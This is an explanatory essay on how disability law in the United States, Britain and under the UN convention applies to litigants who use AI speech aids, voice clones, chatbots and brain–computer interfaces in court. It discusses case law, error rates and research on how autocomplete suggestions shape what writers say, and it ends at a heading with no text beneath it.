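American law already has a test for what help a disabled person can insist on. Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 forbids state and local governments, including state courts, to discriminate against disabled people in their services. *Disability Access in California Courts* (2024), a talk by the disability rights organisation DREDF, explains that this protection covers lawyers, witnesses, jurors and spectators as well as the parties. Employment falls under a separate part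 of the Act.

A litigant must first show a disability, which means a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity. The Department of Justice's *Title II Regulation Supplement* (2024) lists speaking, communicating, concentrating and thinking among those activities. It requires public bodies to read the definition broadly and to disregard the benefit of most aids, including assistive technology, when deciding whether someone is disabled. Even a voice clone that works perfectly therefore doesn't stop a litigant from counting as disabled.

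The person must also be "qualified", which means they meet the essential requirements for taking part, with the help of aids or changes to the rules if needed. Anyone who is sued is qualified to answer the lawsuit.

In *Tennessee v. Lane* (2004), the Supreme Court confirmed that these duties are binding in courthouses. George Lane, who used a wheelchair, had to crawl up two flights of stairs in a county courthouse with no lift to answer a criminal charge. When he returned for another hearing, he refused to crawl again or let officers carry him, and the authorities arrested him for failing to appear. The justices held 5–4 that people in Lane's position could sue a state for damages. They also said states need not use "any and all means" to make their courts accessible.

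The most useful provision for a person who speaks through a device is the rule on effective communication. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 35.160 General* (2019) requires a public body to make its communications with disabled people "as effective as communications with others". The body must supply auxiliary aids where they are necessary for an equal opportunity to take part, in a way that protects the person's privacy and independence. The official list of aids doesn't mention AI, but it includes captioning and accessible information technology and ends with "other similar services and actions", which could cover AI.

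The public body must give "primary consideration" to the aid that the person asks for. Corada's *§35.160 General* reproduces the government's original explanation that people must have an opportunity to request the aid of their choice. A court can refuse that choice if another aid would be effective, but it can't simply substitute the one it finds most convenient. Private companies have more freedom, which matters to someone negotiating with a landlord or an insurer. The Department of Justice's *Communicating Effectively with People with Disabilities* (2026) says only that businesses should work with the person to choose an aid.

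Title II does not generally require public bodies to provide personal devices such as hearing aids, so a court would probably not have to buy a litigant a voice clone. But a litigant who has their own voice app can ask the court to change a ban on phones or AI that keeps them from using it. A public body must make reasonable modifications to its rules when necessary to avoid discrimination, unless it can show that the change would "fundamentally alter" the service.

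Under the communication rules, to refuse an aid the court must prove that it would cause a fundamental alteration or an undue burden, and a senior official must give written reasons. Even then, the court must do whatever else it can to let the person take part. A judge who refuses to let an anxious witness consult a chatbot, for example, must still consider breaks, written questions or more time.

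One recent order shows the test working well for conversion. In the Rhode Island Superior Court's *State of Rhode Island v. Kevin Ford* (2026), a criminal defendant said he was autistic and could not speak in court. The judge let him type into a chat window while a captioner's live transcript appeared on his screen. Ford must use a court-owned laptop, which staff must identify on the record. The order does not mention AI, but a court-owned machine would also be a sensible way to let someone use an AI voice, because the court would not have to worry about what else was running on the person's phone.

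As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether it must allow AI itself as an accommodation in legal proceedings. The nearest case is an employment lawsuit by a Disney World security worker, described in Maynard Nexsen's *Use of AI Tools as a Reasonable Accommodation?* (2026). Her doctor had prescribed Meta smart glasses for her eye problems, but Disney banned smart glasses for all employees. The case was still at an early stage in March 2026. Sidorkin's *AI as an Academic Accommodation for Students with Disabilities* (2025) reports that a few universities explicitly permit or are piloting generative AI for disabled students. However, more help with answers is acceptable in a seminar than in cross-examination.

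### Laurey Packard's late request

A Vermont ruling gives a better idea of how state judges might respond to a chatbot user, although it does not mention AI. The retailer Vermont Country Store was suing Laurey Packard, who had no lawyer. On January 16, 2026, the judge denied two of her motions because she had not set out the facts in the form the rules required. Packard replied the same day that she had cognitive disabilities. She asked the court to let her present facts in a narrative or orally, help her prepare her filings, give her extra time generally, and reconsider the earlier orders.

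In *The Vermont Country Store, Inc. v. Laurey Packard* (2026), Judge Susan McManus of the Vermont Superior Court refused Packard's entire request. She held that an accommodation applies only to the future and cannot excuse a past failure. Packard had not claimed that she was unaware of her disabilities or unable to mention them earlier. This part of the ruling is a warning to anyone who plans to use AI without disclosing it and cite a disability if someone notices.

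The judge also wanted proof. Packard had promised a sworn statement from her doctor but never filed one, leaving only her own unsworn account. Asking for more than that is reasonable, but the ruling is stricter than the regulation's tone suggests. Under the regulation, whether someone has a disability "should not demand extensive analysis", and both decisions McManus cited on this point, from 1998 and 2005, came before Congress broadened the definition in 2008. In Rhode Island, Ford's judge accepted his account with "at least some corroboration" from existing records.

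McManus then said that a diagnosis would not have helped Packard anyway, because someone who could write filings like hers could follow the rule about stating facts. The filings were organised, used numbered paragraphs and cited specific sources, and Packard produced them at a speed "nearly without precedent" in the judge's experience.

That reasoning could disadvantage disabled people who rely on AI. A chatbot produces numbered paragraphs and quick replies whether or not its user could have done so unaided. A litigant who conceals the chatbot may persuade the judge that they need no help, so disclosing it would be in their interest. Nothing in the ruling suggests that Packard used AI, so this is a concern for future litigants rather than a criticism of the result.

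The judge refused to help Packard draft her filings, holding that such help would fundamentally alter the court's role because a judge who checks one side's papers is no longer neutral. That argument doesn't apply to software that a litigant uses at home. Some courts also offer help that stops short of drafting. The New Mexico Judiciary's *ADA Court Guide* (2025) describes a statewide scribing programme in which trained court staff assist people without lawyers. A scribe, like speech-to-text software, can write down what someone says without advising them on what to say.

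McManus did allow Packard to ask for a specific number of days if she proved her disabilities and showed that they required more time for a particular task.

### Litigants in federal court

Unlike Packard, a defendant in a federal court in Missouri could not rely on the ADA in *Kyndryl v. Cannady* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Time-and-a-Half Accommodation for Allegedly Disabled Pro Se Litigant* quotes Chief Judge Beth Phillips, who explained that Title II applies to "public entities" and that the federal judiciary is not one. The Act defines public entities as state and local bodies and certain railways.

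Phillips said her court tries to provide reasonable accommodations anyway. But the defendant, who alleged post-traumatic stress disorder and panic attacks, had asked to be excused from all hearings, whether in person, by video or by phone, and to have 50% more time for every deadline. The judge replied that no court could promise never to need him at a hearing. To support his request for extra time, he offered a three-year-old note recommending "time and a half for education purposes", which was little evidence that he needed it in a lawsuit.

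The main protection for disabled litigants in federal court is the judiciary's own policy. Illinois Lawyer Now's *A Doubleheader Federal Court Accessibility and Tribal Sovereign Immunity* (2025) explains that the Judicial Conference, which makes national policy for the federal courts, has told all of them to accommodate people with communication disabilities. Its guide requires courts to provide interpreters or other auxiliary aids to those taking part in proceedings. The constitutional right to due process also applies but is much less specific. The Rehabilitation Act, one of the main federal disability statutes, does not cover ordinary federal courts.

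The policy can still produce generous results. In *Goldup v. Casino* (2025), a man with dyslexia asked a federal court in California to let him argue orally because he struggled to write. The judge found his written arguments clear but gave each side ten minutes to speak remotely, "in the interests of justice". McManus treated good writing as evidence that Packard needed no accommodation, but this judge allowed a modest one anyway. It probably helped that Goldup asked before the decision and that his request imposed almost no burden.

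Judge Rosenstengel banned AI from oral argument in her federal courtroom in Illinois. The ADA does not cover federal courts, so a litigant who speaks through an AI voice has no ADA claim against the ban. The Judicial Conference policy gives him a good reason to ask for an exception, but he probably could not sue to enforce the policy.

### British and international law

Britain's Equality Act 2010 resembles the American law but has no equivalent of its rule that gives primary consideration to the person's own choice. A service provider must make reasonable adjustments when its practices, or the lack of an aid, would put disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, meaning one that is more than minor or trivial. The provider must anticipate what disabled people in general will need, not wait for someone to ask.

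However, the Act exempts judicial functions. It covers a court service's failure to install a hearing loop, but not a judge's decision to forbid a speech app while someone gives evidence. Judges must still conduct a fair hearing, which is why Habib could win her appeal, and they have detailed official guidance on how to treat disabled people.

For criminal trials in England and Wales, Parliament went further in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. A court can give a vulnerable witness any device it considers appropriate to help them receive questions or give answers despite a disability. It can also appoint an intermediary, who conveys the questions and answers and explains them as far as necessary. The intermediary must first declare that they will do this faithfully. The device provision is wide enough to include an AI voice. The intermediary provision shows that English law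 permits some rewording of evidence when a responsible person does it openly.

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities is broader still. Article 13 requires effective access to justice "on an equal basis with others", with procedural accommodations for all participants, including witnesses. UN guidance from 2020 says that these accommodations, unlike ordinary reasonable accommodations, have no exception for undue burden. The convention's definition of communication includes accessible technology. Article 22 protects the privacy of health information, which gives disabled people an argument against having to reveal a diagnosis in open court. But the convention has limited practical force in Britain, which ratified it without making it directly enforceable in domestic courts, and in the United States, which signed it but never ratified it.

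### Applying the test to four AI tools

A voice clone that reads out a person's typed words should easily pass the American test. It lets the person communicate, and they still choose the words, so a court would struggle to show that the clone fundamentally alters a hearing. The court could offer an ordinary synthetic voice instead and argue that it is equally effective. That might justify not paying for a clone, but it is a poor reason to stop someone from using one they already have.

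A voice clone raises one problem when its user is a witness of fact, because the software generates the tone of each sentence. Wexton found that her clone made everything sound "like some big proclamation", because the recordings used to make it came mostly from speeches, although ElevenLabs said that its technology lets people speak with "the emotion and passion they feel". Jurors should know that the tone is not evidence of how the witness feels, and the judge can tell them so in a sentence without naming the witness's condition.

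A rewording tool is harder to assess. Someone with aphasia might type a few broken phrases and let AI turn them into a sentence. Posner saw nothing strange in a human doing similar work for Reed, and described the interpreter she had asked for as almost literally a "mouthpiece". But the appeal judges decided only that the earlier rulings against Reed did not prevent her from suing over the lack of an interpreter, not that the state court had to provide one.

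A court should accept an AI tool that rewords a person's typed legal arguments and speaks them, since it accepts lawyers, who reword their clients' arguments far more. Testimony needs more care, because making a witness sound more certain changes the evidence. The witness could confirm each sentence before the software speaks it, and the court could keep what the witness typed for the other side to inspect. If the witness can't reliably tell whether a sentence is what they meant, a trained human intermediary would be safer.

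One British tribunal dealt sensibly with a reworded statement, although the issue was language rather than disability. According to didlaw's *Did the use of ChatGPT AI to draft a witness statement invalidate* (2025), the claimant's first language was Greek and she had used ChatGPT to generate her statement. The tribunal refused to treat this as invalidating her evidence. It took her use of ChatGPT into account when deciding how much weight to give the evidence, which it could do only because it knew she had used it.

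A **chatbot that suggests answers** fails the test for testimony, because a witness is questioned to find out what the witness knows. *Deponent's Use of A.I. to Answer Deposition Questions Barred* (Berman, 2026) describes *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*, a federal case in Michigan. During a deposition, Delta's lawyer noticed that the self-represented plaintiff seemed to be reading from her screen, and she admitted that ChatGPT was open. The judge told her not to use "any other AI platform, any other person, any other anything" to help her answer. According to eDiscovery Today's *Case Where Plaintiff Tried to Use ChatGPT in a Deposition is Dismissed* (2026), the same judge had already granted the plaintiff several accommodations for her asserted disabilities, so the judge was not indifferent to access. The judge later dismissed the case because the plaintiff had repeatedly failed to hand over evidence.

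However, *Jones* did not rule on AI as an accommodation. The plaintiff cited her disabilities as a reason to record the deposition, but she defended ChatGPT as a substitute for a lawyer who would tell her when to object. McManus's ruling in Vermont cites an earlier decision that the ADA does not give people a right to be represented by a non-lawyer, which would be an obstacle for a litigant who wanted a chatbot to run their case.

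A better request would be for software that explains the questions. A witness with a learning disability may need a long question broken into short ones, and an intermediary in an English court can already do this. The witness still has to answer. A court that allowed software to do the same would have to check the rephrased questions, because a small change in wording can make a question leading.

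An **avatar** is usually the hardest aid to justify, because a synthetic face doesn't help a person speak. If Jerome Dewald could not speak continuously, he could have used a synthetic voice or taken breaks. Someone who finds it unbearable to be looked at might have a better argument, but a court could offer a screen or an audio link. A prerecorded avatar also can't answer a judge's questions. Using one to deliver a prepared argument probably does no harm if the court knows what it is and the litigant can respond afterwards, which is a reason to permit it but doesn't prove that it is necessary.

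Disabled people's organisations don't always want signing avatars. In 2018, the World Federation of the Deaf and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters warned against using them in place of human interpreters for live or important communication, but accepted them for fixed information, such as standard announcements. If a deaf witness asked for a human interpreter and the court offered an avatar to save money, the court could not defend that choice as progress for accessibility.

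### When asking is already disclosing

Anyone who needs permission to use AI reveals that use by asking. The Ninth Circuit's *Federal Disability Law and the Federal Judiciary* tells people to name the accommodation they need and to say enough about their disability to explain why they need it. If the accommodation affects how they conduct the case, as extra time for a brief does, they must file a motion. For these litigants, a separate duty to tell the judge about AI would add almost nothing.

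The request often reveals far more than an AI disclosure would. The ruling in Packard's case discusses her alleged cognitive disabilities over several pages, the order in Ford's names his diagnoses, and a popular law blog republished the Missouri defendant's account of his panic attacks. Some courts let people make such requests confidentially, but a litigant who does not know this may choose to struggle rather than ask.

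A ban on AI makes the problem worse. Under a ban like Rosenstengel's, a person who could otherwise just switch on a speech app has to explain their health to get an exception, even though nobody objected to their use of AI.

The aid can also expose its user without any request. *Client Use of AI as an Organizing Focusing Tool* (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026) discusses *U.S. v. Heppner*, in which a federal judge in New York decided that a defendant's exchanges with an AI system about his case were not legally privileged. A person who has trouble organising their thoughts may tell a chatbot everything before meeting a lawyer, and prosecutors could then read it. Ford's order bars anyone from looking at the contents of his court laptop without his permission, and bars the prosecution from using anything obtained that way.

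American disability rules already separate what an aid does from why a person needs it. When it isn't obvious what a service dog is for, staff at a public building may ask whether the owner needs it because of a disability and what task it performs, but they may not ask what the disability is or demand documents. A court could likewise ask whether speech software reads out, rewords or supplies the user's answers, and it would not need a diagnosis if the software only reads them out.

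The simplest solution for conversion is to let everyone use it. Howorth argues that courts should make their ordinary procedures accessible instead of granting exceptions to people who can prove they need them. If any litigant may use captions or text-to-speech, a person with motor neurone disease does not have to explain why they need either. Supporters of strict rules could object that people with no disability would use the software too, but those people would gain little advantage, since they would still have to write every word themselves.

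## Whose words they are when a machine completes the message

Many people who speak through a device use software that finishes words and sentences for them. Someone who types with their eyes may need a minute or more for a short reply, so without these suggestions they may be unable to take part in a conversation. The suggestions also make it harder to tell who wrote the reply. People who see AI as a communication aid assume that it conveys the person's message, and people who would ban it from testimony fear that it supplies its own, but the same program can do both in one sentence.

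### Interpreters and the language-conduit doctrine

Courts have long had to decide when a go-between's words count as the speaker's own. In *United States v. Nazemian* (1991), an undercover drug agent testified about what the defendant had told him through an interpreter. The agent did not understand the language, and the interpreter did not testify.

This raised problems under two rules. Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is a statement made out of court and offered as proof of what it asserts, but a defendant's own statement is not hearsay when the prosecution uses it against them. A criminal defendant also has a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them, mainly by cross-examining them. Neither rule excluded the English words if they were Nazemian's, but both might if they were the interpreter's.

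In *Nazemian*, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held that translated words can belong to the original speaker. When they do, the District Court of the Virgin Islands explains, a defendant cannot complain that she had no chance to confront herself. An interpreter who only passes on the message is a "language conduit". According to *United States v. Garcia*, a later decision that recounts *Nazemian*, judges decide case by case whether the words count as the speaker's own. They consider which side supplied the interpreter, whether the interpreter had a motive to mislead, how skilled the interpreter was, and whether later actions were consistent with the translated words. *Confrontation and the Law of Evidence* (2014) notes that many federal appeals courts have adopted these factors. The Ninth Circuit discussed them again in 2024, in *United States v. Ulises Lucas-Hernandez*, and upheld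 the conviction of a man who had objected to a border agent's translation of his Spanish.

Other courts reject the conduit approach. Library of Defense, a guide for Oregon defence lawyers, describes a 2008 case in which a bilingual school tutor interpreted for a person reporting sexual abuse to the police. Oregon's Supreme Court treated the translation as double hearsay, so the speaker's statement and the tutor's version of it each needed a hearsay exception. *A Defendant's Right to Confront His Translated Statements* (2014) reports that the Eleventh Circuit has also departed from the conduit approach. Bolitho, in *The Hearsay and Confrontation Clause Problems*, argues that the doctrine rests on a false premise about interpreting. That seems right, because languages don't match word for word and an interpreter has to choose the wording.

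The *Nazemian* factors fit AI moderately well. A court can ask who chose the software and how often it makes mistakes. Software has no motive, but its suggestions can favour one answer. People who use speech aids can often read a sentence before the device speaks it, whereas a defendant who knows no English cannot check an interpreter's English. This chance to check is probably the most important protection for speech-aid users, but the factors omit it.

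The doctrine should also worry these users, because it often helps prosecutors use translated words against the speaker. If a device drops the "not" from a suspect's denial, a court that treats the device as a conduit will attribute the resulting confession to the suspect.

### Facilitated communication

Even a skilled and honest go-between can write the message without knowing it. In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who is typing or pointing at letters. The method spread from Australia to the United States around 1990 and seemed to show that people who had never spoken could write fluent sentences.

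Researchers checked this with message-passing tests, in which the disabled person sees something that the helper doesn't and then tries to type what it was. In a well-known American experiment, Wheeler and colleagues (1993) tested 12 autistic people with their usual helpers, sometimes showing both people the same picture and sometimes different ones. When the pictures differed, the typed answers never named the autistic person's picture but sometimes named the helper's. Other controlled tests found much the same. Most helpers seem to have been sincere and to have guided the typing without noticing, as people do with a Ouija board pointer.

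A trained helper with no reason to lie would do well on the first three *Nazemian* factors, so those factors are a poor way to find out who wrote a message. In a message-passing test, the disabled person has to convey something that only they could know.

*State v. Stubblefield* shows that a criminal conviction can depend on whose words they are. Marjorie Anna Stubblefield, a Rutgers University professor, used the method with D.J., a 29-year-old man with cerebral palsy. Courthouse News reports that she guided his hand as he typed on a small keyboard. She had sex with him and maintained that he had consented. In 2015, a New Jersey jury convicted her of two counts of first-degree aggravated sexual assault.

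The jurors did not hear from Rosemary Crossley, who had pioneered facilitated communication in Australia and had spent three days assessing D.J. on video. According to Daily Nous' *Stubblefield Convictions Overturned*, the trial court excluded her evaluation as unreliable because she had used the method during it. The defence said her conclusions did not rely on the parts of the evaluation that used it.

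Koblitz (2017), writing for three appeal judges, ordered a new trial. According to Inside Higher Ed, a jury rather than a judge would then assess Crossley's conclusions. The court ruled on Stubblefield's right to present a defence and did not find that D.J. had written the messages. No second jury considered the matter, because Stubblefield pleaded guilty to a lesser charge in 2018.

The defence was at least arguing about the right kind of evidence, because answers D.J. gave without anyone touching him could show what he understood in a way that more typing with a helper could not.

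Unlike people using facilitated communication, users of most AI speech aids press the keys or move their eyes without help, and many could write the whole message unaided if they had enough time. It would be unfair to distrust them because facilitated communication has been discredited. But when software supplies most of a sentence, the words can stop being the user's own without the user noticing.

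### How speech aids complete a sentence

People ordinarily speak at more than 150 words a minute, while some users of text-based aids manage about two, according to *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026). Designers try to close this gap with software that predicts what the user is about to write. Older versions counted which words usually follow the previous few. Language models can use much more of the conversation and suggest whole sentences. Frisch and colleagues describe systems that could also listen to people nearby or use a camera to work out what the user might want to say. This could be welcome in a café, but in cross-examination, software that picks up the lawyer's question and suggests a reply is giving the witness live assistance, even if the witness also needs it to speak.

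SpeakFaster, a Google system, is an early example of a language model that completes sentences for disabled users. The user types the first letter of each word, and the model offers up to five sentences that fit. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "ishpitb", for "I saw him play in the bedroom". If the right sentence doesn't appear, the user can spell out a word, or pick a near miss such as "I saw him play in the backyard" and replace the wrong part. The bedroom and backyard sentences both fit the letters and sound natural, so a listener would have no reason to suspect a mistake, even if it could ruin an alibi.

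The model relied heavily on what the other person had said. In simulations with only initials typed, it produced the right sentence about two-thirds of the time when it had the earlier conversation, and about half as often when it didn't.

One way to measure the user's contribution is in bits of information. If software offers five complete replies before the user types anything, choosing one supplies at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A letter picked at random from the alphabet supplies log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. A small contribution can still be authentic. A witness who nods supplies only one bit, but everyone in court has heard the question. When software writes five possible replies, the court doesn't know what the witness's other options were, and the true answer may not have been among the five.

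SpeakFaster helped the two men who tested it with eye-tracking keyboards type faster. Both had ALS, the most common form of motor neurone disease. One went from 4.05 to 6.54 words a minute on scripted replies and from 4.37 to 6.38 on replies he composed himself, although there were too few of the latter to rule out chance. The other reached 10.4 words a minute, compared with his usual 8.1. For nineteen people without disabilities who typed by hand, the software made scripted replies about 13% faster and unscripted ones about 10% slower. They got between 1.5% and 4% of words wrong on scripted replies, with no significant difference between SpeakFaster and an ordinary phone keyboard.

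In a more recent study, Tobias Weinberg, a researcher who has used communication aids full-time for over a decade, trained a model on seven months of his own messages and then used it in daily life for three months. Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues report in *I, Robot?* (2025) that he accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, or about 2%. He averaged 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without, but his speed varied so much that they call the improvement marginal.

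He most often accepted a single word. Once, when he was describing research, the model added "and later analyzed the themes in the responses". He accepted this because it was accurate, although he had not intended to say it. Nobody would mind this in a conversation about research, but a witness who did the same would be giving evidence that came from the software.

### Speech decoded from the brain

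People who cannot type at all may be able to use a brain–computer interface, which turns brain activity into words. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS who used one for nearly two years. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech movements. As he tries to speak, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he is attempting. Language models then find the most likely sentence from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and a synthetic voice modelled on his old one can read it aloud.

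He averaged 56 words a minute, compared with fewer than seven using his earlier methods, and kept a full-time job. When researchers gave him sentences to repeat, the latest decoder got 99.2% of words right. It did less well in daily life, where 53.3% of 183,060 sentences came out entirely correct and he corrected another 12.9%. He rated 26.1% as mostly correct, and about 8% were wrong. He judged strictly, so a sentence with "cat" instead of "cats" did not count as entirely correct, and he often ran several sentences together.

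Some of the mistakes were obvious, such as "very decision because you will see so many jokes", but others were hard to spot. He marked "thank you and i will have this later" as having one wrong word, and a reader can't tell which. Language models favour likely sentences, which removes many errors but makes some of the remaining ones sound natural.

Researchers usually measure these mistakes by the word error rate:

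(words substituted + words deleted + words inserted) ÷ words the person intended

*From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* describes an earlier decoder that got 2.5% of words wrong over more than eight months, and older systems that got about a quarter wrong. At 2.5%, a witness who gives 400 words of testimony can expect about ten errors. If five of those words are negations such as "not" or "never", and every word is equally and independently likely to be wrong, the chance of getting at least one negation wrong is 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%. At the newer decoder's best rate of 0.8%, the witness can expect about three errors, and the chance falls to about 4%. These figures are rough because real errors cluster in difficult passages.

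The error rate also weights all errors equally. If a witness means "I did not sign it" and the device produces "I did sign it", the error rate is 20%, because one of the five words is missing. "I didn't sign it" keeps the meaning but has an error rate of 40%, because it substitutes one word and deletes another. Frisch and colleagues suggest also measuring whether the meaning survived and whether users think the sentence matched what they intended. A court would learn more from those measures than from the error rate.

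Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Don't put words in my mouth*, that hearing speech can falsely activate a brain–computer interface. This is a problem for witnesses who use one, because they spend much of their time listening. Courts should therefore ask for a test of the witness's own device while someone else is talking.

Slower methods avoid some of these errors but take far longer:

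| Method | Words a minute | Time for 400 words |
|---|---|---|
| Very slow text-based aid (Frisch and colleagues) | 2 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Eye-gaze keyboard, one man's own replies (Cai and colleagues) | 4.37 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| The same man with SpeakFaster | 6.38 | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| Brain–computer interface (Card and colleagues) | 56 | 7 minutes |
| Ordinary speech | 150 | Under 3 minutes |

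A court that must make communication as effective for disabled people as for others can hardly insist on the slowest method. It could instead let a witness keep word completion and abbreviations but stop the software from using the lawyer's question. SpeakFaster's abbreviations worked about half as often without the conversation as context, but for contested facts the restriction is probably still justified.

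### What suggestions do to the writer

A speaker who notices a wrong word will want to correct it, but a suggestion that changes what they want to say is harder to deal with because they may agree with it afterwards.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue for one side, and these people were about twice as likely to argue that side. In a later survey, 45% of people who had received favourable suggestions said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone and 26% of those who had received critical suggestions. Most people did not notice that the suggestions were one-sided.

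Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested the same effect on 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), on topics including the death penalty. People who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted. The researchers tried warning people about the bias before or after they wrote, but "nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

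*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 1,291 of the writing sessions from 2023 to find out how this happens. If a writer saw at least one suggestion about a topic, such as loneliness, the odds that the topic appeared in their post were about four times as high. For text that people typed entirely themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Some of this link may run the other way, because the software was continuing what the writer had started, so someone already writing about loneliness would see more suggestions about it.

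Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 new participants while replaying their writing sessions to them. People generally felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. One denied being influenced, pointing out that they had not used some of the suggestions. Two others said they came to trust the assistant and began accepting sentences without reading them to the end.

None of these experiments involved testimony, and the researchers made the assistants one-sided on purpose. Ordinary software may have a weaker effect, and a view about social media is probably easier to shift than a memory of where someone was last Tuesday. But witnesses also answer vaguer questions, such as whether a driver seemed angry or a manager sounded threatening. A suggested adjective could easily influence those answers, and the witness might sincerely deny being influenced.

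### Testing who wrote the words

If a witness discloses that their speech aid uses AI, the court knows to be careful but still doesn't know who wrote a particular answer. The easiest check, as with rewording tools, is for the witness to approve each sentence before the aid speaks it. A witness who reads carefully will catch "backyard", but a tired one may not. Frisch and colleagues suggest that users may accept longer predictions as they tire. Approval shows that the witness was willing to adopt the sentence, but not that they would have said it without the suggestion.

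The witness also needs a way to approve a sentence without using the software being checked. A helper in facilitated communication who had unknowingly written a sentence could just as easily guide the person's hand to "yes". The man in Card and colleagues' study could use his eyes to correct and rate what the speech decoder produced. A lawyer can also check an important answer by asking the question in two opposite forms, first whether the witness signed the contract and later whether it is true that they never signed it. If the witness answers both consistently by blinking or moving their eyes, the original answer is unlikely to be missing a "not".

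Message-passing tests can show whether a person can communicate through a device at all. Before the hearing, an independent assessor could turn off the device's camera and microphone, show the witness one of ten pictures and ask what it was. Someone guessing among the ten would get three in a row right only once in a thousand attempts. But a witness who can name a picture may still accept an answer the device suggests about a contract, so passing the test doesn't prove that everything they say later is their own. Aphasia or fear might also prevent someone from naming a picture on demand, so a court should not conclude from a failed test that they have nothing to say.

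Personal questions are a poor substitute for pictures in testing whose words a message contains, because the model may be able to answer them. When Weinberg began telling someone his family history, his model completed the story accurately from details he had mentioned only once or twice in seven months of messages. If a judge had asked him about his childhood, the model might have supplied the answer from its training data.

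The best evidence about a particular sentence is a log of what the witness typed, what the software suggested and what the witness accepted. Such a log is technically feasible, since Jakesch and colleagues recorded all of this down to the keystroke. A lawyer could see from it that the witness typed "I saw him" and the software added "in the bedroom", and could ask about the addition. The judges in *R v FGD* valued a written record of a witness's exchange with AI for a similar reason. Some products don't keep enough detail. Weinberg's app counted the suggested words he accepted in each message but did not store the length of each suggestion. A lawyer could not tell from even a perfect log whether a suggestion the witness rejected changed what they typed next. Words from a brain decoder are harder still to check, because the only record is the software's estimates of the sounds the person was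 attempting.

Logs can also protect honest speakers. After Weinberg started using the new app, a friend told him they kept wondering whether he or the AI was talking. The logs show that about 98% of his messages contained no accepted suggestion.

But Weinberg disliked being recorded. He avoided swear words and dark jokes, and once went back to an ordinary notes app to complain about a neighbour. His log covered nearly everything he said to anyone in person, which is far more than a court needs. A court should ask only for the log of the testimony, and the witness should be able to stop recording on leaving the witness box, so that they can talk as privately as other witnesses can.

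## How listeners judge speakers who use AI

Weinberg's friend knew that Weinberg used AI and began to doubt his words, though they were almost always his own. Most listeners make the opposite mistake and take AI-generated words as the speaker's own, because nobody has told them about the AI and they don't think to ask. Both mistakes matter to the dispute over whether disclosure informs listeners or prejudices them.

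People often confuse three effects: listeners may fail to notice AI, they may distrust a speaker who admits to using it, and they may start to distrust everyone once they suspect that AI is in use. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) measured all three in one experiment. The researchers asked 647 Americans to imagine an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note from a friend or a cover letter from a job applicant. ChatGPT had written all the emails, with light editing, but different groups were told different things about where the email came from. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence. A score of zero is the average for the whole study.

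| What participants heard about the email | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | +0.39 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot might have written it | +0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it all and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

People who were told nothing about AI rated Alex as highly as people who believed Alex had written every word. Yet 46% of participants had themselves used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

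Raising the possibility of AI made people slightly more critical. If they weighed the two possible origins by how likely each seemed, their score reveals how likely they thought it was that a chatbot had written the email:

(0.39 − 0.13) ÷ (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.2

Even people the researchers had just reminded about chatbots put the chance at about one in five. They put it at about one in seven for the cover letter.

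The experiment took place in late 2024 and used imaginary emails, and the last group was told about a use of AI that took the least possible effort. People may be more suspicious of AI use now, and they would probably mind lighter use less. Even so, the result is a good argument for a duty to disclose AI use without being asked, since people who assume that Alex wrote the email have no reason to ask.

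### Spotting AI in writing

Listeners who wonder whether a speaker is using AI may still be unable to tell. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments in which 4,600 people read short self-descriptions from professional, dating and home-rental profiles, some written by people and the rest generated by language models of the time. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. Paying them for correct answers didn't help much, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right.

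The participants tended to agree with each other, though, because they relied on the same bad clues. They took mentions of family and the use of "I" as signs of a human author, although neither was reliable. They were also slightly more likely to suspect AI when a text contained grammatical mistakes, which were in fact more common in the human texts. When the researchers used these habits to select AI-generated profiles that would seem human, readers judged 66% of them to be human, compared with 52% of the profiles that people had written.

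This result is now old and comes from older models, and practice may improve detection more than it suggests. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer reported in 2025 that five people who often used chatbots for writing judged whether AI had written each of 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong on only one. An article gives a reader far more evidence than a short profile, and those five had unusual experience. But a judge who reads AI-drafted claims every week may also become good at recognising them.

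A judge with a little experience of AI could do more harm than one with none if they trust the signs of AI use that lawyers already share. People confidently rely on bad clues, so a judge who suspects AI should ask the litigant about it before drawing any conclusion from the style.

### Cloned voices and faked video

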